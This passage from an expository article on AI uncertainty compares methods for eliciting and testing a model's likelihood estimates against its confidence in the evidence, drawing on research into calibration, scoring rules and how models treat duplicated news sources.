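| Reliability of the evidence | "List the documents you used and the main weakness of each. What probability would you have given without them?" |
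| Range of reasonable opinion | "What are the lowest and highest probabilities that well-informed people could defend using this evidence? What would they disagree about?" |
| Responsiveness to new information | "If you searched for one more hour, by how many percentage points would you expect your probability to move? What finding would move it most?" |

Asked about an election, a model might answer that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, that the estimate would have been 50% without two small polls, that anything from 45% to 70% is defensible, and that another hour of searching would move the estimate by about two points. A reader would learn that the evidence is thin but that more searching tonight probably won't help.

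Each answer also gives a tester a prediction to check, such as the probability the model would give without the documents.

Asking a model for more than one figure can make its likelihood estimate worse. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, had models give five estimates of the same probability and a weight for each, in effect asking for a second-order distribution. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked for the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most weight on 1% and 2%. The weighted average was 1.925%, almost the same as the 2% the model gave when asked for one figure. The standard deviation of the five estimates is about 1.3 percentage points.

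The match wasn't that close on every task. On problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights as well as several estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Averaging the estimates using those weights, instead of equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from the request rather than the calculation. A cautious developer would therefore ask for the likelihood first, in a separate request, and check that the questions about evidence don't change it. Jhang tested the accuracy of the average, but not whether a wide spread of estimates indicated weak evidence.

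A direct question can also work less well than a calculation. Yang and colleagues found that betting prices identified ambiguous questions better than the model's stated probability that a question was ambiguous. Models might likewise be poor at rating their evidence as "weak" or "strong" but better at giving specific figures that someone else could use to work out a rating.

### Comparing several versions of one model

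Developers can also get an interval without asking the model to describe its uncertainty. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin trained five adapters for each of three small open models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays unchanged. The five adapters differed in their settings and in the random sample of training data they used, so each was a reasonable way to fit the same data.

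An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that the adapters give it. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. If the adapters give Paris 55–80% and Lyon 15–40%, the system answers "Paris". If one adapter prefers Lyon and the ranges become 35–80% and 15–60%, the system returns both cities. For open-ended questions, it first groups different wordings of the same answer.

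On multiple-choice questions, these systems committed to one answer 73–91% of the time and were right in 89–98% of those cases. In a more relevant test, the researchers replaced the passage that each question was about with a different one. On a set of conversational questions, the systems then committed to an answer 4–8% of the time, down from 31–48%. A standard model with a threshold tuned to answer the same number of original questions still answered up to 16% of the altered ones.

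Results on trivia questions with a passage show why a measure of evidence could add something to a likelihood. With Google's Gemma model, the lower probability and the ordinary token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, both scoring 0.850 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the lower probability was much better at telling the correct passages from the replaced ones, scoring 0.882 compared with 0.568 for the token probabilities. With Alibaba's Qwen model, however, a different measure of disagreement among the same adapters detected replaced passages better than the lower probability did.

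However, the lower probability doesn't separate likelihood from confidence. A figure of 60% could be the bottom of a range of 60–62% or of 60–95%. A statement of both would need to give either both ends of the range or the lower end and a central estimate.

The adapters can also agree for reasons unrelated to evidence. In tests by Manchingal and colleagues, the Gemma system committed to an answer for 97% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones. Its answers to the harmful requests were refusals, which the original model's safety training had made the standard response. If training can make all five adapters agree on a refusal, it can presumably make them agree on a common factual mistake too. The method also runs five adapters for each question and requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

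### Finding out why a model is unsure

Repeated answers can reveal why a model is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers varied most. They then used a second model to classify the cause, based on the ten answers, as ambiguity in the question, a gap in the first model's knowledge, or both.

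When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen. Its explanations showed that it knew Meighen replaced Borden in July, so the answers varied because the question was ambiguous. When asked what energy changes occur in a battery-powered torch, a model gave five answers that started with electrical energy and five that started with chemical energy. The second model identified the missing fact, that a battery stores chemical energy.

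To check the labels, Nan and colleagues rewrote the questions to make them clearer and measured how much the disagreement fell. On AmbigQA, for Meta's Llama 3 8B, disagreement fell by 37% when the label was ambiguity and by 24% when the label was missing knowledge. It fell more for ambiguity, as it should if the labels are right, but the difference is not large. Either the rewriting also supplied useful information, or many of the labels were wrong.

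They then searched the web for the facts that the second model had identified as missing and gave them to the first model. GPT-4o's accuracy on the physics questions it had been unsure about rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. The baseline was the model's accuracy with no extra text, so an ordinary search on the question might have produced some of the same gain. Still, a named missing fact is more useful than a wide interval because the reader knows what to look up.

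Nan and colleagues describe an earlier method by Hou and colleagues that rewrites the question before the model answers it. In the cricket example, one version could ask for the sovereign state and another for the countries within the United Kingdom. If the model answers each version consistently but the answers differ between versions, the original question was ambiguous. If its answers to a clear version still vary, the model lacks knowledge. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this method cost more than twice as much as their prompts. It also separated right from wrong answers on MMLU-Pro less well than plain confidence, scoring 0.779 for GPT-5 and 0.635 for Gemini.

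These methods would help when a user's question is unclear, but "Who will win the election?" is clear. A model could switch between the candidates for either forecaster's reason. Its explanations might show which reason applies, if the second model checked them for evidence as well as ambiguity.

### Whether models use probability words consistently

An AI system that states a likelihood in words also has to use those words for the same probabilities as its readers do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic had 19 models assign probabilities to 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar figures for most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The models' figures were generally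 somewhat higher than people's, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

The researchers also tested the mapping in both directions. A model received a number, chose a word for it, and later gave a number for that word. Most models gave roughly the original number, but a few did no better than chance.

A model may know what a word usually means without using it that way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) examined the phrases that 13 models used while answering questions from 11 collections. The paper measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict it, then averaged this confidence for each phrase, such as "I think". A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still pass this test, as long as it was consistent.

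The averages predicted the model's internal confidence fairly well within one collection but less reliably in others. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.08 to 0.12. Most models kept the phrases in a similar order across collections, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between the orderings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen model they tested. The models apparently distinguish hedging from not hedging much more reliably than they distinguish one hedge from another.

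One remedy is to work out what each phrase means for a particular model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, first scored models' answers using a table of what 115 phrases mean to people. For GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, these scores were worse than chance at separating right from wrong answers. The researchers then fitted new values to the phrases based on how often answers containing them were correct. The new values worked better than other methods that need only one answer. But Liu and Cohan's results suggest that values fitted on one kind of question may not suit another.

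All three studies treat uncertain phrases as expressions of one quantity. They don't show whether a model that writes "low confidence in the evidence" uses those words for weak evidence, for an unlikely claim or for both.

### A published fact-check that puts a weakness in the wrong place

At least one public tool produces paired statements of likelihood and confidence in the style of ICD 203. *The Truth is Out There. Now Go Find It*, an article on a personal website, describes the tool, a long prompt that makes an AI agent search for evidence, rate its sources and write a structured report. The author developed and tested it only with Claude. *R0052* (2026), the index to a set of 14 fact-checks from 31 March, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the model that produced them.

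In the first fact-check, *C001 — ICD 203 Defines Nine Tradecraft Standards* (2026), the model rated the claim "Almost certain (95-99%)" and its confidence "High". The only reason it gave for a probability below 100% was that it had been unable to read the full PDF of the directive and had relied on other sources that quoted it.

This explanation is about the basis for the judgment, so it belongs with the confidence level. Instead, the model used it to lower the probability, and didn't mention the problem when it rated its confidence as high. Lowering the probability slightly was reasonable, since secondary sources can be wrong, and high confidence may be reasonable too, because four sources agreed. But a reader who looked only at the confidence level would not learn that the model hadn't read the main document. The model also called its sources independent because they came from different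 communities, which doesn't show that each was based on its own check of the directive.

The instructions may have contributed to the confusion. According to the article, the agent applies the ICD 203 probability scale to claims but gives open-ended questions a confidence rating. This makes the rating look like a substitute for a probability rather than a separate judgment about the basis for that probability.

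A single fact-check can't show how often models make this mistake, or whether another model would have done better. Moving the explanation to the sentence about confidence would correct this fact-check: "ICD 203 almost certainly (95–99%) defines nine standards. Confidence in this estimate is high because an official web page and three other sources agree, although I could not read the directive itself."

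## What outcomes can and cannot show about each statement

Outcomes can show whether an AI system's likelihoods are good, but they show much less about whether it describes its evidence accurately. If the system gives many claims a 70% chance, a tester can check whether about 70% of them come true. But if it adds that its evidence for one claim is weak, whether that claim turns out true or false doesn't show whether the evidence was weak. To test that, a tester needs more than a single outcome, such as several outcomes with the same underlying probability or a later estimate to compare with the first.

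### Why the Brier score rewards an honest likelihood

If a claim's true chance is q and a forecaster states p, the Brier score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score, where lower is better, is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only honesty makes the first term zero.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) sets out the standard distinction between proper and strictly proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if no statement has a better expected score than the truth, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. A rule that gave every forecast the same score would be proper but would give forecasters no reason to be honest. The Brier score is strictly proper.

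The same is true of the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a claim turns out false, having given it 99.99% instead of 99% raises the forecaster's Brier score from 0.98 to 1.00, but raises the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 9.2.

Any such score needs many claims to be a useful measure of a forecaster. Among 100 independent claims that each have a 70% chance of being true, the share that turns out true will typically differ from 70% by four or five percentage points. A hundred outcomes can therefore distinguish a 70% chance from a 50% chance, but not reliably from a 65% chance.

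### Why one outcome cannot score a spread of probabilities

Now suppose the forecaster reports a second-order distribution, which spreads belief over several possible values of the probability. The tester still sees only whether the event happened, so each report has just two possible scores: A if it happens and B if it doesn't. If the right probability is p, the expected score is pA + (1 − p)B. A forecaster who is unsure of p averages this over the values that p might have. Because the expression is a straight line in p, the average is

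mA + (1 − m)B,

where m is the mean of the forecaster's distribution. The spread has no effect.

The two election forecasters both have a mean of 50%, so any given report has the same expected score for both. If a wide distribution is the best report for the forecaster who knows nothing, it is also the best report for the one with rigorous polls. No rule that scores a single yes-or-no outcome can give both of them a reason to report their own distribution and no other, so no such rule is strictly proper.

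One obvious rule is to compute the Brier score of the reported distribution's mean. All distributions with the same mean then get the same score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains more generally that a score that first reduces a distribution to a summary is typically proper but not strictly proper.

Another rule works out the Brier score for each probability in the distribution and averages the results. For a distribution with mean m and variance v, this gives

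(m − y)² + v,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The variance is now a pure penalty. The table applies both rules to four reports with a mean of 50%, and the scores are the same whether or not the event happens.

| Reported distribution | Score of the mean | Average score over the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50%, with no doubt | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| As after 500 recoveries in 1,000 patients | 0.250 | 0.250 |
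| As after one recovery in two patients | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible | 0.250 | 0.333 |

A forecaster who knows nothing can improve their score from 0.333 to 0.250 (lower is better) by claiming to be sure that the probability is 50%. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) found this flaw in several published methods for training neural networks to report their epistemic uncertainty. In the paper's example of a coin with an unknown bias, a system that minimises the average score will "always pretend full certainty", no matter how many tosses it has seen.

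Some of these methods add a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, in which every probability is equally plausible. The larger the penalty, the wider the reported distributions and the less sure the system looks, even with the same data. With the logarithmic score and a particular weight on the penalty, the best report is the one Bayesian updating would give, but it still depends on the starting distribution the developer chose.

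*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the negative result to a large class of scores. The published version leaves open whether some other score might work, but the straight-line argument above rules out any strictly proper one. One of the paper's theorems, that certain scores are not even proper, is too strong. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score of the mean meets the theorem's conditions and is proper.

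Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to checking a second-order distribution, which describes probabilities, against an event. A direct check would need a sample of true probabilities for the same case, and each case has only one. They conclude that learning about this kind of uncertainty requires a prior, so different starting assumptions can justify different answers from the same data.

### The same problem for ranges

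Reporting a range instead of a distribution doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a rule gives exact forecasts their Brier score (lower is better) and gives the range 10–90% a fixed score whatever the outcome. If the fixed score is 0.20, a forecaster whose probability is exactly 50% would score 0.25 by reporting it honestly and 0.20 by claiming the range. If the fixed score is 0.25 or more, a forecaster who really holds the range can do at least as well by saying 50%. Giving the range different scores for the two outcomes doesn't help, because the same conflict then arises with 50% or some other exact probability.

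Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, cite several proofs that no strictly proper score exists for probability ranges, including one by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane from 2012. They attribute this to indecision. One report may have a better expected score at some probabilities in the forecaster's range and a worse one at others, so the range alone doesn't determine which report is best.

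A forecaster who must give one figure can choose it with the maximin rule, which Chau and colleagues apply to forecasts, but that figure hides the range. For the best worst-case Brier score, the rule selects the probability in the forecaster's range that is closest to 50%. A range of 60–80% becomes 60%. Ranges of 48–52% and 10–90% both become 50%, so the tester can't tell the careful election forecaster from the uninformed one.

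Singh and colleagues reply that a forecast usually has a user, whom the impossibility proofs leave out. The user has to turn the range into a decision, perhaps by averaging the probabilities in it or by preparing for the worst. Fröhlich and Williamson included a user in a 2024 paper, but only one who prepares for the worst. In the newer proposal by Singh and colleagues, the user tells the forecaster which methods they might use and how likely they are to use each one, and then picks one at random.

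In a simplified version for a yes-or-no event, the forecaster enters a lower and an upper probability, and the user tosses a coin to decide which one gets a Brier score. The forecaster agrees to judge their prospects by their own lower probability if the lower entry counts, and by their own upper probability if the upper entry counts. Someone whose range is 40–80% then does best to enter 40% and 80%. Misstating either figure is risky because they don't know which one will count.

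The method depends on that agreement. A forecaster whose probability is exactly 60% will enter 60% twice, however little evidence they have. The score gives people who hold a range a reason to state it honestly, but it doesn't make anyone reveal how good their evidence is. One outcome also can't show that 40–80% was a more reasonable range than 30–90%.

### Two outcomes from the same source

The straight-line argument fails when the tester can observe the same source twice. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) treats it as an established principle that several observations can make it possible to elicit properties that cannot be elicited with only one.

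Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. You draw a coin and toss it. The chance of heads is 50%, as it would be with a bag of fair coins, and no number of single tosses of different coins would tell the two bags apart. Now toss each coin twice. With the mixed bag, both tosses land heads

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%

of the time, compared with 25% for fair coins. The difference of 0.16 is exactly the variance of the coins' probabilities, since each is 0.4 away from the mean and 0.4² is 0.16. In general, if the tosses of each coin are independent,

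chance of two heads = m² + v.

| Bag of coins | One toss lands heads | Both land heads | One of each | Both land tails | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 50% | 41% | 18% | 41% | 0.16 |
| Half two-headed, half two-tailed | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

This lets a tester score a statement about spread with the ordinary Brier score. The tester asks for the chance that one toss will land heads and the chance that two tosses of the same coin both will. Each question is about an ordinary event, so the Brier score works for both. For the mixed bag, the honest answers are 50% and 41%, from which the tester can calculate the stated variance as 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16. A forecaster who wrongly treats the coins as fair will say 25% for two heads and get a worse average score on that question, 0.268 compared with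 0.242 for the honest answer.

The tester needs many coins because a single pair of tosses shows almost nothing. Similarly, a doctor who started with a uniform prior and saw one of two patients recover should give a 30% chance that the next two will both recover, but those two outcomes can't show whether 30% was right. To check that, the tester would have to follow many new treatments about which doctors had made the same statement.

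### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, turn this idea into a general test. In their example, a model gives each X-ray in a group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans may be ambiguous, or each may be clear to a doctor but not to the model. If one doctor labels each scan, about half the labels will be "cast" in either case. If two doctors label each scan independently, they will agree only half the time on the ambiguous scans but every time on the clear ones.

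A model passes the test for higher-order calibration if, across all the cases for which it gives the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Suppose a model gives every coin a 50% chance of being one that lands heads 90% of the time and a 50% chance of being one that lands heads 10% of the time. It would pass with the mixed bag and fail with the bag of fair coins, although its 50% likelihood of heads is calibrated for both.

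Nobody can see the true probabilities, so in practice the tester collects k independent labels for each case and checks whether they match the pattern the model's distribution predicts. With one label per case, this is ordinary calibration. With two, it checks the mean and the variance. More labels reveal more of the distribution's shape, but slowly. For yes-or-no questions, the guaranteed limit on the error in recovering the whole distribution includes a term of 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two labels and 0.10 for a hundred. The tester also needs many cases. By the paper's formula, learning the pattern of pairs to within 0.1, with 95% probability, takes about 1,000 pairs for each group of cases.

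Ahdritz and colleagues tried the method on 10,000 small photographs of things such as trucks and deer, each labelled by at least 50 people. They used half the photographs to adjust an image classifier's estimates and half to test them. The classifier's estimates of how much people would disagree became more accurate as the number of labels per photograph rose, and having more than two labels clearly helped. When the classifier attributed its uncertainty mostly to gaps in what it had learned, the photographs tended to show objects from odd angles or in tight close-up, which people still recognised easily. Photographs it marked as mostly ambiguous were often of poor quality, and people did disagree about them.

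This is progress because outcomes can now show that a system's report of its own ignorance is wrong. But higher-order calibration doesn't test confidence in the evidence as a whole. The box of two-headed and two-tailed coins has the largest variance possible at 50%, yet someone who has counted the coins has an excellent basis for saying 50%. The variance measures how much a closer look at each coin could reveal, not how much evidence supports the description of the box.

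The need for independent labels also rules out many questions that people ask forecasters. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome, which happens only once, as does an election. Where repeated labels exist, they may not be independent. If two doctors read the same earlier report before looking at a scan, they will agree more often, and the tester will overestimate the variance. A developer can have a large AI model label a case any number of times, but those labels show how the model's answers vary, which may not match how real outcomes vary.

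### Scoring how far an estimate moves

An election happens once, but a forecaster can revise their estimate many times before polling day. On Monday they can state a likelihood and how far they expect it to move by Friday, when the tester can compare the two estimates. This avoids the obstacle with single outcomes because Friday's estimate is a number, not a yes or no. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* notes that a suitable score can elicit both the mean and the variance of a numerical quantity.

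In a simple version, the system states the expected squared movement of its estimate. In the earlier case, inquiry will move an estimate of 0.6 to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance. The movement is 0.3 either way, so the honest statement is 0.3² = 0.09. If the tester scores the squared difference between the stated and actual squared movement, the system gets its best expected score by stating the true average, just as with a likelihood.

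The movement should also match an improvement in the forecasts. An honest forecaster who states p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 0.6. After the inquiry it is 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.21 at 0.3, for an average of 0.15. The fall of 0.09 is exactly the variance of the movement. This isn't a coincidence. If the later estimate X has mean m and variance v, the average of X² is m² + v, so

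average of X(1 − X) = m − (m² + v) = m(1 − m) − v.

Chau and colleagues describe a measure of epistemic uncertainty based on the same idea. It measures how much a forecaster's expected score would improve if they learned the true probability. For the mixed bag of coins, learning which kind of coin you hold would reduce the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09. This improvement of 0.16 equals the variance found from the pairs of tosses.

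A tester with enough events can therefore compare the stated movement with the actual movement, and the actual movement with the improvement in the Brier score. The table shows why both comparisons are necessary. Each forecaster starts at 0.6, which matches the event's overall chance of 60%.

| What the forecaster does with new information | Average squared movement | Brier score before | Brier score after | Improvement |
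|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns that the chance is 90% or 30%, and says so | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Learns that it is 80% or 40%, but overreacts and says 90% or 30% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Learns nothing, but moves at random to 90% or 30% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| Ignores the new information | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The first three forecasters could all have predicted the movement in their estimates perfectly. Only the improvement in the Brier score shows that one overreacted and another changed their estimate for no reason. The last forecaster passes both comparisons if they predict that their estimate won't move. To catch this, the tester could give the same information to another forecaster and see whether that person's score improves.

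The direction in which a system's estimates move provides a further check, because they should not rise or fall on average as the system gathers evidence. If a system's estimates typically rise by five points after another hour of searching, it should have started five points higher.

A forecaster who controls the later estimate can also make it fit the prediction. Someone who estimates 60% and predicts no movement could keep saying 60% after learning that the chance is 90%. This raises their expected Brier score by 0.3² = 0.09, so scoring the later estimate against the outcome discourages such misreporting unless the penalty for a wrong prediction about movement is larger. An independent forecaster could make the later estimate instead, but it may then differ because the two people disagree rather than because of new information.

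This method suits AI systems best of the methods here, because a developer can run it on thousands of questions and check the same day whether the system's estimates moved as much as it said they would, without waiting for the events. Checking the improvement in the Brier score takes longer, unless the questions already have known answers. The method tests responsiveness to new information over a stated period. It doesn't test whether the sources were reliable, and a system with poor sources can correctly predict that another hour won't help.

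### What current tests of AI systems measure

Most tests of uncertainty in AI systems assess only the likelihood. Some check calibration, and others measure how well a system's figures separate right answers from wrong ones, as Yang and colleagues did with their intervals.

A third kind of test measures how often a system guesses when it could have declined to answer. A low rate is useful to someone who wants to avoid false statements, but a system that declined every question would score 0%. Whether to guess should also depend on the likelihood that the answer is correct and how harmful a mistake would be, not directly on the quality of the evidence. A system may sensibly decline to call a coin toss even though it has excellent evidence that the coin is fair.

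These tests don't measure whether a system describes its evidence accurately. If two systems gave the same answers and likelihoods, but one added accurate descriptions of its evidence and the other added "strong evidence" or "weak evidence" at random, they would get identical results for calibration, for separating right answers from wrong ones and for guessing.

Researchers who want to evaluate reports of ignorance often use indirect tests, because, as Chau and colleagues explain, there is no correct value to compare them with. They list three:

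- In selective prediction, the system declines the cases where it reports the most uncertainty, and the tester measures its accuracy on the rest.
- In out-of-distribution detection, the tester adds cases unlike anything in the training data and checks whether the reported uncertainty is higher for them.
- In active learning, the system asks for labels on the cases where it reports the most uncertainty, and the tester measures how quickly it improves.

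Selective prediction mainly tests the likelihood, since a system with good likelihoods can use them to choose which answers to withhold. Out-of-distribution detection is closer to a test of confidence in the evidence, but it covers only one weakness in that evidence, and a system could pass by recognising unusual inputs without being able to estimate how much it has learned about ordinary ones. Active learning comes closest because a system does better if it can identify where new evidence would help, although the improvement also depends on how well it learns from the labels.

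### Accuracy and confidence among security officials

The largest published test of probability judgments by security officials is also about likelihood. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries. Between 2015 and 2023, the officials, then students at four military colleges, estimated the chances that statements were true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

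The officials were very overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their score more than this knowledge improved it.

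A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading a warning that earlier participants had been overconfident. They averaged 0.274, better than the 0.291 averaged by those who saw no warning. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution, which didn't require the officials to learn anything about the subjects.

These were quick answers to a survey, and finished intelligence reports may be better. Friedman describes three smaller studies of real forecasts, with conflicting results. A study of 1,514 Canadian forecasts found underconfidence. Another, of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation, found overconfidence that decreased over time. A third, of 99 American forecasts, found both, depending on the subject. Friedman's survey results therefore show how officials judge probabilities by intuition, but don't establish that official reports are equally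 overconfident.

Friedman also ranked the officials by "certitude", the average distance of their estimates from 50%, and found that those with higher certitude were less accurate. Certitude is calculated entirely from the likelihoods, so this finding isn't evidence about confidence levels. The officials didn't rate their evidence, so the study can't show whether such ratings would have been any good.

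Checking whether high-confidence judgments come true more often is not enough to test the confidence labels. Suppose analysts give each of 200 events a 70% chance, 100 with high confidence and 100 with low confidence. If they have already allowed for weak evidence in their likelihoods, about 70 events in each group should happen. If 75 happen in the high-confidence group and only 60 in the other, the labels predict accuracy, but only because the likelihoods were wrong. The analysts should have stated a lower likelihood where their evidence was weak.

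A good confidence level should predict how much an estimate will change when more information becomes available. Among estimates of 70%, those made with low confidence should move further than those made with high confidence, and their Brier scores should improve more. An intelligence agency could test this using past reports on questions it has addressed more than once. It would first have to track its accuracy, and Friedman notes that American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such data systematically, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

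## Whether a model's stated confidence follows its evidence

A statement about the evidence is useful only if it changes when the evidence does. Testers can check whether it does by changing the evidence and asking again. This is easier with an AI system than with a human analyst, because the system can answer the second time without access to its first answer.

An AI system's evidence may include documents a user gives it, web pages it retrieves, and the output of tools such as a calculator. A tester can list, remove or replace all of these. The rest of the system's evidence comes from training texts, which it can't list.

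The model also can't count its training texts. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, trained a small model on simulated news that included false claims about invented people, each repeated in ten copies. The model absorbed 86% of these claims when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim once. Whether such a model believes a claim therefore shows very little about how many reports it saw, let alone how many were independent. Often it could honestly say only that it learned the claim in training and doesn't know what the claim was based on.

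### A test that changes the evidence

The tester asks the model for a likelihood and for its confidence in the evidence, changes one feature of the evidence, and asks again in a new conversation. The table shows what should happen.

| Change | Likelihood | Confidence in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add independent, equally strong sources for and against the claim | Same | Higher |
| Add copies of a source | Same | Same |
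| Reveal that a source is unreliable | Closer to what it would be without that source | Lower |
| Add irrelevant text | Same | Same |

Mixed sources are the most informative change to test because they should affect only one of the two statements. Learning that a source is unreliable should affect both, so a model that expresses a single sense of doubt in two ways could still pass. Mixed sources may also leave the range of reasonable opinion wide while making the evidence more reliable, so testers should ask about the range and the reliability separately.

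The irrelevant text shows whether a longer prompt alone makes the model more confident. In Yang and co-authors' experiment, a model gave narrower intervals as it saw more examples, but the experiment could not rule out prompt length as the cause.

Suppose three newspapers report that a minister has resigned, but all three reprint the same news agency report. Before anyone reads them, the chance of a resignation is 50%. Reports of this kind are right 65% of the time, whether they say that a minister has resigned or that he has not. One article raises the likelihood to 65%. Three independent articles would raise the odds to (0.65/0.35)³, or about 6.4 to 1, which is a likelihood of 86%. But these three are copies, so the likelihood should stay at 65%, and confidence in the evidence should be the same as after one article. A good answer would be: "There is a 65% chance that the minister has resigned.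 All three articles reprint one agency report, so this rests on a single source."

Suppose a fourth paper's own reporter, who is equally reliable, writes that the minister is still in office. The likelihood returns to its starting value of 50%, but confidence should be higher than it was then, because there are now two independent sources instead of none. If the agency had withdrawn its story as an invention, the likelihood would also return to 50%, but confidence would fall.

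Real articles often fall between copies and independent reports, for example when each newspaper separately phones the same official. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports are worth. If the correlation between the reports' errors is 0.3, three that agree are worth about 1.7 independent ones, which would make the likelihood 74% in the example. If the correlation is 0.6, they are worth about 1.3, which would make it 69%.

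### Copies of one source

Copying is common in real news. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet, and their sample would have missed many other copies.

They then showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. Without a news report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted after reading reports from invented news outlets.

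| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation even when the note instructed them not to. The increases in acceptance from one report to three copies were not statistically significant for the Gemini models, and Flash already accepted almost every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note but overreacted, seemingly treating it as a warning. It should have accepted about as many claims after three copies of one source as after one report, but it accepted none and rejected true claims as well.

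When "unsure" was also an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the false claims after one report, 41% after three copies and none after three different wordings. "Unsure" could mean a likelihood near 50% or weak evidence, so these results don't show whether the model's likelihood estimate or its confidence in the evidence changed.

Newer models can do much better when told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 artificial cases, each with two sources and three reports per source. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on each other, so each case had one correct probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right weight to reports from the same source. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three fully dependent reports as about 2.9 independent ones, which would raise the 65% in the wire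 example to 86%. GPT-6 Luna's answers stayed too close to the starting probability. The two accurate models reasoned before answering, but the researchers had turned reasoning off for the other two, which may explain much of the difference.

Instructing a model to count each source once is a risky remedy. In some cases, the reports shared a source label but their errors were independent, so each report deserved full weight. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly in these cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044.

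Outside such experiments, a system must first work out which reports share a source, and the text may not contain enough information to do so. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, point out that origins can't be recovered exactly if the same text could have come from different ones. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the versions that a language model had reworded. Comparing the names and numbers in the articles identified 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source. A model that reads three differently worded articles may therefore have to say that it can't tell whether they are independent.

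A second AI model's agreement is also weaker evidence than an independent check. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

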